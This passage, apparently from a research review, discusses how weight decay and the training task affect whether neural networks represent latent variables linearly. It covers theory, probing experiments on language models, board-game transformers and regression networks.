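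Unlike the grokking experiments, the theorem uses a weight norm that sums the cubes of the neurons' sizes instead of their squares, and it assumes that the network trains on the whole addition table, so it doesn't address unseen pairs. It also requires the network to use every frequency. Addition modulo 113 has 56 frequencies, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used only five. Morwani and colleagues trained their own networks with a small explicit weight penalty.

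### Where the hidden preference is weak or absent

Margin maximization can be extremely slow. According to Lyu and Li, the weight norm eventually grows like (log t)^(1/L), where t is training time and L is the number of layers. In a two-layer network, doubling the norm requires quadrupling log t, for example by training for 10¹² steps instead of 1,000. In one of their experiments, the training loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far smaller than any positive number the 64-bit format can store. Their theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so in practice softmax collapse can stop margin maximization long before it has much effect. The final direction of the weights may also not achieve the largest possible margin.

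With a squared-error loss, the argument doesn't apply, because a logit that is too large increases the error. In linear regression, gradient descent stops at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. For example, the earlier model with three weights only has to make them sum to 3. Starting from (0, 0, 0), it reaches (1, 1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm. Starting from (2, 0, −2), it reaches (3, 1, −1), because nothing shrinks the differences between the weights. A small starting norm can therefore substitute for weight decay, but a large one can leave these differences in the final weights.

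StableMax is a less obvious exception, because the theorem applies only to losses that fall exponentially, and the StableMax loss falls only as a power of the logits. If the loss is 1/m² for a margin of m, an example with a margin of 5 has 8 times the influence of one with a margin of 10, and the ratio is still 8 after both margins double. Examples with small margins still have more influence on training, but their share doesn't keep growing as the margins scale up. The StableMax runs are therefore better evidence against the objection than another λ = 0 run with the ordinary softmax would be.

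⊥Grad, by contrast, supports the objection. When used with plain gradient descent, it makes each update perpendicular to the weights, so small steps hardly change the norm. The network can then lower its loss only by finding a better direction at nearly the same norm, which is another way of favoring efficient weights.

### Telling the two claims apart

Several reliable cases of generalization at λ = 0 refute the claim that weight decay is always needed. The claim that training needs some preference for small norms is much harder to refute. A rising weight norm doesn't refute it, because a network trained on cross-entropy can increase its norm and its normalized margin together.

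A better test would compare each generalizing network with a memorizing one that fits the same training data. The comparison should use normalized margins for networks trained with cross-entropy, and norms at equal training error for those trained with squared error. If networks regularly generalized even when the memorizing solution was more efficient, a preference for small norms couldn't be the reason. Kumar and colleagues come close to this test with runs that use squared error and no weight decay, but they report only that the norm increased. The sparse example of Notsawo and colleagues shows that the squared norm is sometimes the wrong thing to minimize, although only in a linear model.

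The missing experiment on linear readability is simpler. Researchers could train the StableMax network at several values of λ, including zero, and measure both forward and reverse R² for the cosine and sine of the sum. Without decay, much of the random initial weights would probably remain, so the cosine might be perfectly decodable on new pairs but account for only a small share of the features' variance.

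## Can the training task alone make latents linear?

In theory, the training task alone can make latents linearly readable. If the correct output probabilities depend on the latents in enough different ways, a network that learns those probabilities must represent the latents linearly, with or without weight decay. But the task doesn't limit what else the features contain, and training may not find the best solution.

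### Recovering latents from class labels

A classifier learns to name the class of an image and never has to output the latents behind it. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove that the best possible classifier still recovers those latents up to a linear map, meaning that f(x) = Az for some fixed, invertible matrix A. They make these assumptions:

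- The d latents form a point z on a sphere of radius 1, and the network has exactly d features.
- Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere. Its examples cluster around the centre with a density proportional to e^(κ v_c · z), so a larger κ means a tighter cluster.
- All classes are equally common, and the differences between their centres span all d dimensions. This takes at least d + 1 classes.
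- The input x is a continuous function of z, possibly a very nonlinear one, that never gives two different latents the same input.
- Training reaches the exact minimum of the cross-entropy loss on unlimited data.

The proof compares two ways of writing the odds between classes:

1. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.
2. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of class a against class b are κ(v_a − v_b) · z, which is linear in the latents.
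3. The network's log-odds are (w_a − w_b) · f(x), where w_a and w_b are its readout weights. This is linear in the features.
4. At the minimum the two are equal for every pair of classes. Taking d pairs whose centres differ in independent directions gives d linear equations, which determine f(x) from z and z from f(x).

For example, take two latents, κ = 10, and three classes centred at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The log-odds of the first class against the third are 20z₁, and those of the second against the third are 10(z₁ + z₂). If the network's log-odds for an image are 12 and 14, then z₁ = 0.6 and z₂ = 0.8.

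This argument doesn't depend on weight decay, and the labels can be nearly meaningless. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for networks trained to treat each example as its own class.

The argument works only if the classes overlap. For the image in the example, the correct prediction is 88% for the second class and 12% for the first, and these percentages locate the image between the two centres. A large network can instead memorize the label of each training image and predict it with near certainty. Its log-odds then no longer track z. After complete neural collapse, a probe can't distinguish between training images of the same class.

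### How close training gets

Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data, using a nonlinear network to turn latents into inputs. The table gives forward R² on held-out data. Each row below the first changes one setting.

| Setting | Forward R² |
|---|---|
| 5 latents, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 0.998 |
| 10 classes | 0.975 |
| 20 latents | 0.821 |
| κ = 50 | 0.655 |
| Normal distribution around each centre | 0.996 |
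| Laplace distribution around each centre | 0.854 |

Only the last two rows violate the assumptions about the data, and one of those violations barely changes the score. The lowest score comes from κ = 50, where those assumptions hold. The classes there are so tight that coarse features alone nearly minimize the loss, which leaves little gradient for learning finer ones. The assumption that training reaches the exact optimum therefore seems to be the most fragile.

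The latents were still readable when random labels replaced up to 80% of the true ones. This noise pulls all the probabilities towards each other, so the log-odds are no longer exactly linear in z, although Reizinger and colleagues argue that it leaves the best logits unchanged. The result is therefore better than the theorem would predict.

Networks trained to name the category of simple objects were also probed for other properties. On 3D Shapes, the correlation between an object's true size and the probe's estimate was 0.21 when the probe used raw pixels and 0.99 when it used features from a trained ResNet-18. This test did not include an untrained network, and random features can sometimes do as well as trained ones. A test on ImageNet photographs did include untrained networks. Linear probes on trained classifiers predicted most of 17 human-labelled factors better than chance, but some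 factors, such as whether an image was unusually dark, could also be read from the untrained networks.

### Networks with spare features

The theorem makes the features an exact linear image of the latents partly because it gives the network no room for anything else. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, remove this restriction. If the labels depend on n′ independent directions in the latents and the network has at least n′ features, every optimal solution has the form

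f(x) = Az + ν(z)

where ν(z) is the unused part of the features, as in the free-feature model with no penalty, and can be any function at all. If the labels depend on all the latents, the task therefore makes them readable, but it doesn't make them dominate.

The training task doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read a latent that doesn't affect the labels. In one simulation, the labels depended on 8 mixtures of 16 latents, and a linear probe recovered only about half of the latents' variance. Because at most three latents were active at a time, a method that looks for solutions with few nonzero values could recover nearly all of the variance.

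With fewer than n′ features, the best solution is generally nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt compared linear and nonlinear encoders on a task with n′ = 8. The nonlinear encoder achieved a lower loss with 2, 4 or 6 features, but both did almost perfectly with 8 or 10. Training can therefore favor encoding latents nonlinearly when a network has too few features, even if nothing penalizes its weights.

### Many questions about the same latents

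Multitask training leads to linear latents for a similar reason. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, consider a network that receives noisy observations of a hidden point with D coordinates and has to answer several yes-or-no questions about it. Each question asks which side of a boundary (a line, if D = 2) the point is on. After t observations with noise of size σ, the correct probability of "yes" is

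P = Φ(√t · (c · μ − b) / σ)

where μ is the best estimate of the point, c is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary, b sets the boundary's position, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability therefore reveals how far μ is from the boundary. With σ = 0.2 and t = 4, a probability of 84% means a distance of 0.1, and 98% means about 0.2.

Distances from D boundaries that face in independent directions are enough to locate μ. The theorem therefore requires at least as many tasks as latent dimensions, boundaries that span all of those dimensions, and some noise. Without noise, every correct probability is 0 or 1 and shows only which side of the boundary the point is on. The sigmoid that turns logits into probabilities has almost the same shape as Φ, so the logits of an optimal network are nearly linear in μ. Because the logits are also linear in the features, μ can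 be read linearly from the features. With many more tasks than dimensions, the coordinates also end up in perpendicular directions.

Vafidis and colleagues used a fixed random network to scramble the observations before feeding them to a recurrent network with 64 units. For D = 2, they fitted linear probes on three quarters of the space and tested them on the remaining quarter. The median R² was 0.96, close to the maximum of 0.976 that the noise allows.

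Probes did badly when a network was trained on fewer tasks than there were latent dimensions, and improved once there were enough tasks. For small transformers, the probes were almost perfect as soon as the two numbers were equal, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks. This is good evidence that the tasks matter, because the readability of a wide set of random features would not depend on the number of tasks.

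The network also has to answer the questions at the same time. Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two questions but asked only one at a time. The network learned a separate one-dimensional representation for each question, and the researchers could no longer decode the two coordinates.

Features can be ideal for many tasks without giving every latent much variance. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2024) calculates which features would let a simple linear rule learn new tasks with the fewest errors. The best features put the latents in perpendicular directions. When training examples are scarce, these features give little variance to latents that are only slightly informative about the answers, but they give those latents more variance as the number of examples grows. A readable latent may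 therefore have little variance because of the tasks and the amount of data, rather than because there was too little weight decay.

### Predicting the next token

Predicting the next token also involves many hidden yes-or-no decisions, even though language models don't answer a fixed list of questions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) models each token as a complete list of binary concepts. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

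The model gives token y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the context's vector and g(y) is the token's vector of output weights. A concept is linear here if switching it always moves g in the same direction. For example, if gender is linear, g(king) − g(queen) is parallel to g(man) − g(woman).

One argument uses contexts that don't determine the concept, such as gender. Suppose gender is independent of the other concepts and the model has learned the correct odds. Then f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)) equals f(x) · (g(man) − g(woman)) for every such context x, so the two difference vectors can differ only in directions orthogonal to f(x) for all these contexts.

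Contexts that settle the concept need a different argument, because the correct probability of the wrong token is zero, which a softmax can approach but never reach. Here Jiang and colleagues study a small part of the training problem. They keep one context with the concept on and one with it off, and hold their vectors f₁ and f₀ fixed. For each pair of tokens that differ only in this concept, let Δ be the difference between their output vectors. The loss is

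Σ [exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)]

with one term for each pair. They prove that under gradient descent with a suitable step size, the cosine similarity between any two of the Δs approaches 1. Every pair has to separate the same two contexts, and gradient descent's built-in preference for small norms leads each of them to the same direction.

The theorem describes the limit of endless training, and getting close to that limit can take too long to be practical. Let f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (−1, 0), and suppose two pairs start at Δ = (0, 3) and Δ = (0, −3). Without weight decay, training increases the first coordinate of both only logarithmically and leaves the second unchanged. If t is the learning rate times the number of steps, the cosine similarity between the two Δs reaches 0.95 at about t = 70 million. Weight decay with λ = 0.001 leads to the same direction but also shrinks the 3 and −3, so the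 similarity reaches 0.95 at about t = 1,200.

The theorem also greatly simplifies language modelling. It covers one concept at a time, which rules out competition between concepts for directions, and it keeps the context vectors fixed. A second theorem shows that the context vectors align with the token vectors when they are trained too, but it assumes that all the vectors start out perpendicular and equal in length. Neither theorem covers the transformer layers that compute f(x).

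Simulations of the full prediction problem suggest that the result holds beyond the cases covered by the proof. With three to seven concepts with random dependencies between them, the average cosine similarity between token differences for the same concept was 0.97 to 0.997. In Llama 2, Jiang and colleagues compared the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passages with 27 word-level concepts. This difference aligned best with related concepts, but much less closely than in the simulations. Because the comparison used a single trained model, it can't separate the effect of the task from that of weight decay.

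### Adding weight decay to the task

Zhou and Klindt varied weight decay, but they measured axis alignment, which is stricter than linear decodability. A representation is axis-aligned if each feature encodes exactly one latent. The usual score pairs each latent with a feature and averages the pairs' absolute correlations. Suppose two independent latents have equal variance and the features are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Forward and reverse R² are both 1, but each feature has an absolute correlation of only 0.71 with either latent.

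The experiment used a network with five ReLU features, trained on a classification task with five latents and 100 classes. Each value of λ had ten runs of a million updates each, and a run counted as successful if its score reached 0.90.

| λ | Successful runs | Median final score | Median updates to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
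| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

The last column includes only successful runs, so it understates the benefit of weight decay. Without it, seven of the ten runs hadn't reached 0.90 after a million updates.

Weight decay hardly changed linear decodability. In related runs, the R² of a linear fit was about 0.999 without weight decay and 0.995 with λ = 0.03. The task alone was enough to make the latents linearly readable, and weight decay made training much more likely to also separate them within the available time.

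Weight decay may also help steer training toward an axis-aligned solution. Cross-entropy doesn't favor one invertible mixture of the latents over another. To prove that the best solution is axis-aligned, Zhou and Klindt also assume that the latents and features are never negative, and that training favors small activations for a given amount of variation within classes. They name weight decay as one possible source of this bias.

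Under these assumptions, mixing latents is penalized because it raises a feature's average square. For example, suppose two independent latents, z₁ and z₂, each follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. A feature equal to z₁ has an average square of 2. The mixture (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a higher mean, so its average square is 3. Negative weights could lower the mean, but they would make the feature negative for some inputs.

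The three successful runs without weight decay show that it isn't strictly necessary. But a network whose features could be negative scored 0.968 with λ = 0.03, even though the proof doesn't apply to it. In similar networks without weight decay, the latents stayed mixed. This suggests that weight decay does more than speed up training towards a solution that the task already determines.

All these networks had exactly as many features as latents, so their features could not include the arbitrary part ν(z). The sweep therefore can't show how much weight decay is needed to remove that part from a wider network.

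## Are language models trained with more weight decay easier to read linearly?

In the main experiment on this question, linear probes for the sentiment and topic of a text generally did better on language models trained with more weight decay. A lower loss can't fully explain this, but a higher effective learning rate might, because weight decay affects that too. Sentiment and topic are also coarse latents, and other language models trained with only mild weight decay represent much more detailed ones linearly.

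### Probing 38 models

Han and colleagues compared 38 language models in five groups, varying λ within each group. Three groups used Meta's Llama-2 design and two used the OLMo-2 design. Four groups trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computing power. The fifth trained on 140 tokens per parameter, because developers often train small models on far more than 20.

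| Group | Training tokens | Values of λ | λ with lowest loss | Best λ for fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 10 billion | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 billion | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 80 billion | 0, 0.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion, short run | 30 billion | eleven, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
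| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion, long run | 210 billion | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each probe was a linear classifier fitted to a model's activations in one layer, at the last token of a text. One probe classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another sorted news articles into four topics. This was repeated at different layers, and the two accuracies were averaged.

In all five groups, accuracy tended to rise with λ at every layer. A slightly higher λ sometimes gave similar or slightly lower accuracy, but models with λ above the usual 0.1 generally did better than those at 0.1. Han and colleagues don't report an overall figure for the gain.

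### Could a lower loss explain the result?

A model that predicts text better might also represent sentiment and topic better. In the four groups with 20 tokens per parameter, raising λ above 0.1 lowered the loss at first, so it is hard to tell whether any improvement in linear readability there came from better prediction or more directly from weight decay.

The long OLMo-2 runs are more informative, because more weight decay made those models worse at predicting text:

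| λ | Loss on held-out text | Perplexity | Average accuracy on five language benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 13.6 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 13.7 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 15.0 | 0.56 |

Han and colleagues report that probe accuracy tended to rise with λ in this group too. This is the best evidence that weight decay improves readability in some way beyond improving the model's predictions. However, it comes from only four models, and the trend may not hold between every pair of them. Han and colleagues trained three of the models but took the λ = 0.1 model from an earlier project, so a small difference between that model and the others could have a cause other than weight decay.

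### The link with fine-tuning

Han and colleagues mainly studied how well pretrained models learn new tasks, which they call plasticity. They fine-tuned the models on six datasets of step-by-step reasoning, five of language understanding and common sense, and one of safe responses to harmful requests. Models pretrained with λ above 0.1 generally did better after fine-tuning. In four of the five groups, the best λ for reasoning was higher than the λ that gave the lowest pretraining loss.

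Probe accuracy at a model's best layer was strongly correlated with its performance after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest that linearly accessible information helps because fine-tuning then only has to refine the model's representations. But λ affects both measurements, so they could be correlated even if readability didn't help. More weight decay lowered the attention ranks and also reduced overfitting to the training text, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these possible causes. To test this explanation, researchers would have to change readability while keeping λ fixed.

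Weight size could also matter, because more weight decay leaves smaller weights, and the same fine-tuning learning rate then changes them by a larger fraction. Han and colleagues tested other fine-tuning settings in 216 runs on the short-run OLMo-2 models, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00006. Models pretrained with more weight decay still did better, even when each model used its own best settings, so weight size probably doesn't explain the whole benefit.

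*Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), a summary of this work, asks whether a measurement that takes less compute could replace fine-tuning tests. Probe accuracy is an obvious candidate, at least for comparing models that differ in λ.

### Weight decay as an averaging window

Changing λ in AdamW also changes how long each update affects the weights. Let u be Adam's rescaled gradient and γ the learning rate. One step of training is

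θ ← (1 − γλ)θ − γu = (1 − γλ)θ + γλ · (−u/λ)

The second form is a running average in which the old weights count for 1 − γλ and the newest update for γλ. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (Wang and Aitchison, 2025) uses this form to describe the weights as an average of recent updates. The average covers roughly the last 1/(γλ) steps, and older updates gradually count for less.

The settings that Han and colleagues list give these windows at the peak learning rate:

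| Group | Steps in the run | Window at λ = 0.1 | Window at λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 9,500 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 19,100 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 38,100 | 66,700 | 6,700 |
| OLMo-2, short run | 14,300 | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| OLMo-2, long run | 100,100 | 25,000 | 2,500 |

In the first four groups, the window at λ = 0.1 is longer than the whole run, so the random starting weights don't fade by the end of training. Allowing for the changing learning rate, a weight with no gradient in the short OLMo-2 run would keep about 73% of its starting size at λ = 0.1 and 4% at λ = 1.0. Removing the random starting weights could make latents easier to read. But it can't explain much of any improvement above λ = 0.1 in the longer run, where only a few percent of the starting weights would remain at λ = 0.1.

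The same λ can therefore be weak in a short run and strong in a long one. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), the averaging view implies that λ should be divided by K when a run has K times as many steps. The OLMo-2 losses fit this well. The long run has seven times as many steps as the short one, and the best λ fell from 0.6 to 0.1. The best window was about a quarter of the run in both (29% and 25%). *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the best fraction follows a power law in the number of tokens per parameter, rather than staying constant. The long run was tried with too few values of λ to show such a difference.

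### Weight decay as a learning rate

Weight decay can also raise the effective learning rate, one of the mechanisms that Zhang and colleagues identified. Many layers in a language model come just before or after a normalization step, which rescales activations to a standard size. The size of these layers' weights therefore matters much less than their direction. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so an update of the same size changes their direction more.

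Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, use a simple model to predict the size of the weights. If the updates are mostly noise of size 1, each step adds γ² to a weight's average square, while weight decay removes about 2γλ of that square. The two balance when

average square = γ / (2λ)

The typical weight then has magnitude √(γ/2λ), so a step of size γ changes it by a fraction √(2γλ). With OLMo-2's peak learning rate of 0.0004, this fraction is 0.9% per step at λ = 0.1 and 2.8% at λ = 1.0. Raising the learning rate tenfold instead of λ would increase the fraction by the same factor.

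The prediction is fairly accurate for the public OLMo-2 model with about a billion parameters. Between steps 70,000 and 300,000, its main weight matrices were 80–98% of the predicted size. Weights need about one averaging window to approach the balance, so the shorter runs at λ = 0.1 probably never reached it.

Both the window and the fraction depend only on γλ, the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. To test whether λ has a separate effect on readability, researchers could retrain the models with a higher learning rate, lower λ by the same factor, and fit the probes again. If accuracy stayed the same, the averaging window and step size would be enough to explain the results.

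Han and colleagues trained nine OLMo-2 models with three values of λ and three learning rates. At each learning rate, models trained with more weight decay performed better after fine-tuning. But the models with more weight decay also always had a larger γλ. The largest γλ with λ = 0.1 was 0.00008, while the smallest with λ = 0.6 was 0.00012. The sweep therefore can't separate the effect of λ from the effect of γλ. It also didn't include measurements of probe accuracy.

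### What λ changes inside OLMo-2

A further complication is that OLMo-2 was trained with weight decay on its gains but not on its input embeddings. The gains are learned multipliers that set how much each layer adds to the activations. During training, they shrink while the embeddings grow.

Nakatsuka and Kubo measured what share of the signal entering the second layer came directly from the embeddings. In the public model, this share was about 0% after 10,000 steps, 18% after 40,000 and 92% after 100,000. To find the cause, they trained small networks with weight decay on different parameters. The share was 77% with weight decay on the gains but not the embeddings, 32% with weight decay on both, and 5% with weight decay on neither.

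In Han and colleagues' OLMo-2 models, a higher λ would shrink the gains sooner, so the embeddings would probably dominate the early layers sooner too. A probe at a given layer would then receive a different mixture of information. This might not help a probe for sentiment, since the last token's embedding contains nothing about the words before it. The effect also requires a normalization step on each layer's output. Llama-2 doesn't have this step, so the effect can't explain the rise in probe accuracy across all five groups.

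### Coarse latents and missing baselines

Sentiment and topic are easy to guess from individual words, like "dreadful" in a film review or "striker" in a sports report, so a probe can predict them well even if the model represents little of what a text means. For example, sentiment probes on BERT weren't statistically distinguishable from probes on randomized copies of the network.

Han and colleagues don't report a random-network floor. The floor would be the same for every λ within a group because an untrained network hasn't undergone weight decay, so it wouldn't remove the upward trend. But it would help show how much the trend matters.

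They also don't report reverse R² or a similar measure for classes, so we don't know whether the latents made up a larger share of the activations at higher λ. That share can also affect the accuracies, because a probe trained on a limited number of labelled texts can miss a latent with little variance.

For example, one simple probe uses the difference between the average activations of two classes as its direction. Suppose one feature is +a for positive reviews and −a for negative ones, and 2,000 other features are unrelated noise with variance 1. With 8,000 training texts, the probe's score averages about a² for positive reviews and −a² for negative ones. Errors in the estimated direction add noise with a standard deviation of √(2,000/8,000), or 0.5. Accuracy is then 98% for a = 1 but only 69% for a = 0.5, although a perfect linear readout exists in both cases. Ordinary least squares would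 find this readout, but a probe with a strong penalty might not.

The higher accuracies could therefore mean that sentiment and topic took up more of the variance, not that they became linear. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, weight decay increased the latents' share of the variance without changing how well a probe could read them. Fitting the probes on more and more labelled texts could test this. If the differences in accuracy between values of λ disappeared, weight decay would mainly have made the latents easier to find.

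### Board positions with mild weight decay

Small transformers trained on board games without strong weight decay represent much more detailed latents linearly. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on Othello and three variants of it, using AdamW with λ = 0.01. They trained some models on one game and others on two. In one variant, DelFlank, a player's trapped discs disappear instead of changing sides.

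In every game, as in OthelloGPT, linear probes could read whether each square was empty, "mine" or "yours", and adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves. Directions from one game worked nearly as well in another.

λ was a tenth of the usual value for language models, but the runs were very long. A single-game model trained for about 1.2 million steps, and its averaging window was at least 2 million steps, or at least 1.6 times the length of the run. This is similar to the ratio of 1.7 for the short OLMo-2 run at λ = 0.1. A weight with no gradient would keep more than half of its starting size. By this measure, weight decay was mild in both cases, so being able to read board positions linearly can't depend on strong weight decay.

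However, Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once, at a single λ, so their results don't show whether the probes would have done as well at λ = 0 or better at a higher λ.

A comparison within one network shows how much the training data matter. Chawla and colleagues took a model trained on both Othello and DelFlank and gave it move sequences that are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Probes at the fifth layer read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%, even though the DelFlank probes worked well on ordinary DelFlank games.

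DelFlank games almost never produce such sequences. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal under both sets of rules at move 10, so tracking the DelFlank board on these sequences would hardly improve the model's predictions. When Chawla and colleagues shifted the second layer's activations towards DelFlank, the probe's accuracy rose to 77%. The network, λ and input moves were the same for both boards, so weight decay can't explain why one was much easier to read.

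### Other experiments that vary weight decay

Few studies train the same model at several values of λ and then fit probes. No study seems to have done this for language models using sparse autoencoders or steering instead of probes.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) is the closest study, but it added an L2 penalty to the weights of the sparse autoencoder, not to those of the language model it analysed, Pythia-70M. A small penalty roughly doubled the success rate of steering and increased the share of features that appeared in all three autoencoders trained from different random seeds. The settings of the tool used to read a model can therefore change the results a lot even when the model stays the same, so a comparison across values of λ would need to tune the tool carefully for each model.

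Han and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Jae-Hun Lee and colleagues examined vision models trained without labels. Weight decay made the models' features more useful for other tasks, but the standard evaluation methods didn't capture the benefit, so a sweep that relied only on those methods could have missed it.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) varied weight decay in very small networks and counted the neurons that respond to only one feature of the input. Having such neurons, like axis alignment, is a stricter property than linear decodability. When features were very rare, weaker weight decay and longer training produced more of these neurons. The networks started with negative biases that helped these neurons form. Stronger weight decay mostly removed those biases before the networks had seen the rare features often enough to learn them.

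## When does more weight decay make latents harder to recover?

More weight decay makes a latent harder to recover when storing the latent increases the weight penalty more than it reduces prediction error. This is most likely for latents that vary little or occur rarely. It can happen with much less weight decay than it takes to stop grokking networks from learning altogether.

### Targets with little variance

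In the free-feature model of regression, the best solution leaves out any uncorrelated target whose variance is below c, the product of the two penalties. For example, if two targets have variances of 1 and 0.01 and c = 0.04, soft-thresholding subtracts √c = 0.2 from each target's standard deviation, stopping at zero. This reduces the first standard deviation from 1 to 0.8 and the second from 0.1 to 0, so the solution leaves out the second target.

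| | Strong target | Weak target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the predictions | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Forward R² of a probe | 1 | 0 |

Fitting the weak target perfectly would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the penalty but remove only 0.005 from the loss, which is half the squared error. The failure to fit the weak target is hard to see from the network's overall error, because the predictions still account for 95% of the targets' total variance. Most of the remaining error comes from shrinking the strong target, which a probe can undo.

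A target's variance depends on its units, so an important target can have little variance. In the driving data that Andriopoulos and colleagues used, speed has a variance of about 209. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of speed and steering angle is 0.156, which is close to the variance of steering angle because the two are nearly uncorrelated. As the penalties rose, the model would lose the steering angle long before the speed. Dividing each target by its standard deviation before training would give them equal variance.

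When targets are correlated, the model can lose the difference between them. Suppose two targets each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.97. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1.97, for the direction they share, and 0.03, for the difference. With c = 0.04, the model keeps only the shared direction. A probe then predicts either target with a forward R² of 0.985 but gives no information about which of the two is larger.

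These thresholds don't translate directly into ordinary weight decay. In the 1,000-example dataset for the robot arm Reacher, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0097, so the model would lose a direction only if both penalties exceeded about 0.1. Yet Dong and colleagues report that raising λ by 0.0002 can over-compress a network trained on Reacher, so real networks can be much more sensitive than the formula suggests.

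### Measuring the dimension of a curved sheet

Their evidence for over-compression comes from the intrinsic dimension of the features, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the surface where the features lie. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it spans two principal components. Measures based on variance can't distinguish a circle from a two-dimensional cloud, because points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have the same covariance matrix as a round cloud with a variance of ½ in each direction.

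Dong and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours:

1. Measure the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest points, and take the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
2. In D dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power D. If points are spread evenly nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The probability that it lies within r₂/μ is therefore μ^(−D).
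3. The share of points with a ratio above μ should then be μ^(−D). Fit D to the ratios observed across the dataset.

For example, half of all points should have a ratio above 2 if the surface is a curve, a quarter if it is a sheet, and 1 in 64 if it has six dimensions.

In collapsed networks, the estimated intrinsic dimension of the features kept falling after they had settled into a subspace with as many dimensions as there were targets. In some networks for Swimmer, which has two targets, and Hopper, which has three, the features lay along a single curve. In one network for Halfcheetah, a two-legged running robot with six targets, the features had an intrinsic dimension of 3.6. Small neighbourhoods of these features lay close to a flat four-dimensional space, but the whole set needed five dimensions, so the surface was curved.

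The free-feature model doesn't explain the curves. If it lost one of two targets, the remaining features would lie on a straight line. The curvature presumably comes from the earlier layers, which the model leaves out.

Dong and colleagues also prove that a smooth map from a surface can't reach every point of a higher-dimensional surface. So if the features have fewer dimensions than the targets, no smooth readout, linear or nonlinear, can match every possible target exactly. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large error, though, because even a curve can wind close to every point in a square.

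### When fewer dimensions help

The table shows two of the paper's experiments, each with 20,000 training examples. The Halfcheetah network received the robot's joint positions and velocities, while the Cheetah-run network controlled a similar robot from camera images. The score measures how well the Cheetah-run robot ran, out of 100.

| λ | Halfcheetah: dimension | Halfcheetah: test error | Cheetah-run: dimension | Cheetah-run: test error | Cheetah-run: score |
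|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 | 0.281 | 9.8 | 3.35 | 29 |
| 0.0001 | 7.9 | 0.265 | 10.0 | 3.00 | 33 |
| 0.0005 | 7.0 | 0.293 | 6.4 | 2.38 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 6.2 | 0.352 | 5.5 | 2.21 | 55 |
| 0.005 | 3.9 | 0.574 | 4.8 | 2.44 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.703 | 3.8 | 2.73 | 14 |
| Targets | 5.3 | – | 6.1 | – | – |

When a network's features have fewer dimensions than the targets, compressing them further makes predictions worse. When they have more, the effect of compression depends on the data. With many examples and clean targets, as for Halfcheetah, extra dimensions do little harm, and weight decay above 0.0001 only raises the error. With few examples or noisy targets, as for Cheetah-run, a network can use extra dimensions to fit chance patterns in the training set, so the error is lowest when the features have about as many dimensions as the targets.

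The same task can change from one case to the other as the number of examples grows. For a simulated humanoid, features with a dimension close to the targets' worked best with 1,000 to 50,000 examples, but higher-dimensional features worked best with 100,000 to 500,000.

The dimension estimates are rough. Without weight decay, the estimate is 7.9 for the Halfcheetah features but only 6.6 for the network's inputs, even though a network can't add dimensions to its input. Two other estimators gave similar values, and with all three, the Halfcheetah features' dimension drops below the targets' between λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.005.

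Dong and colleagues didn't fit probes, and test error is an imperfect substitute because part of it may come from shrunken predictions, as in the example with two targets. The falling dimension is better evidence that the features lose information about the targets, although weight decay also changes other things about training.

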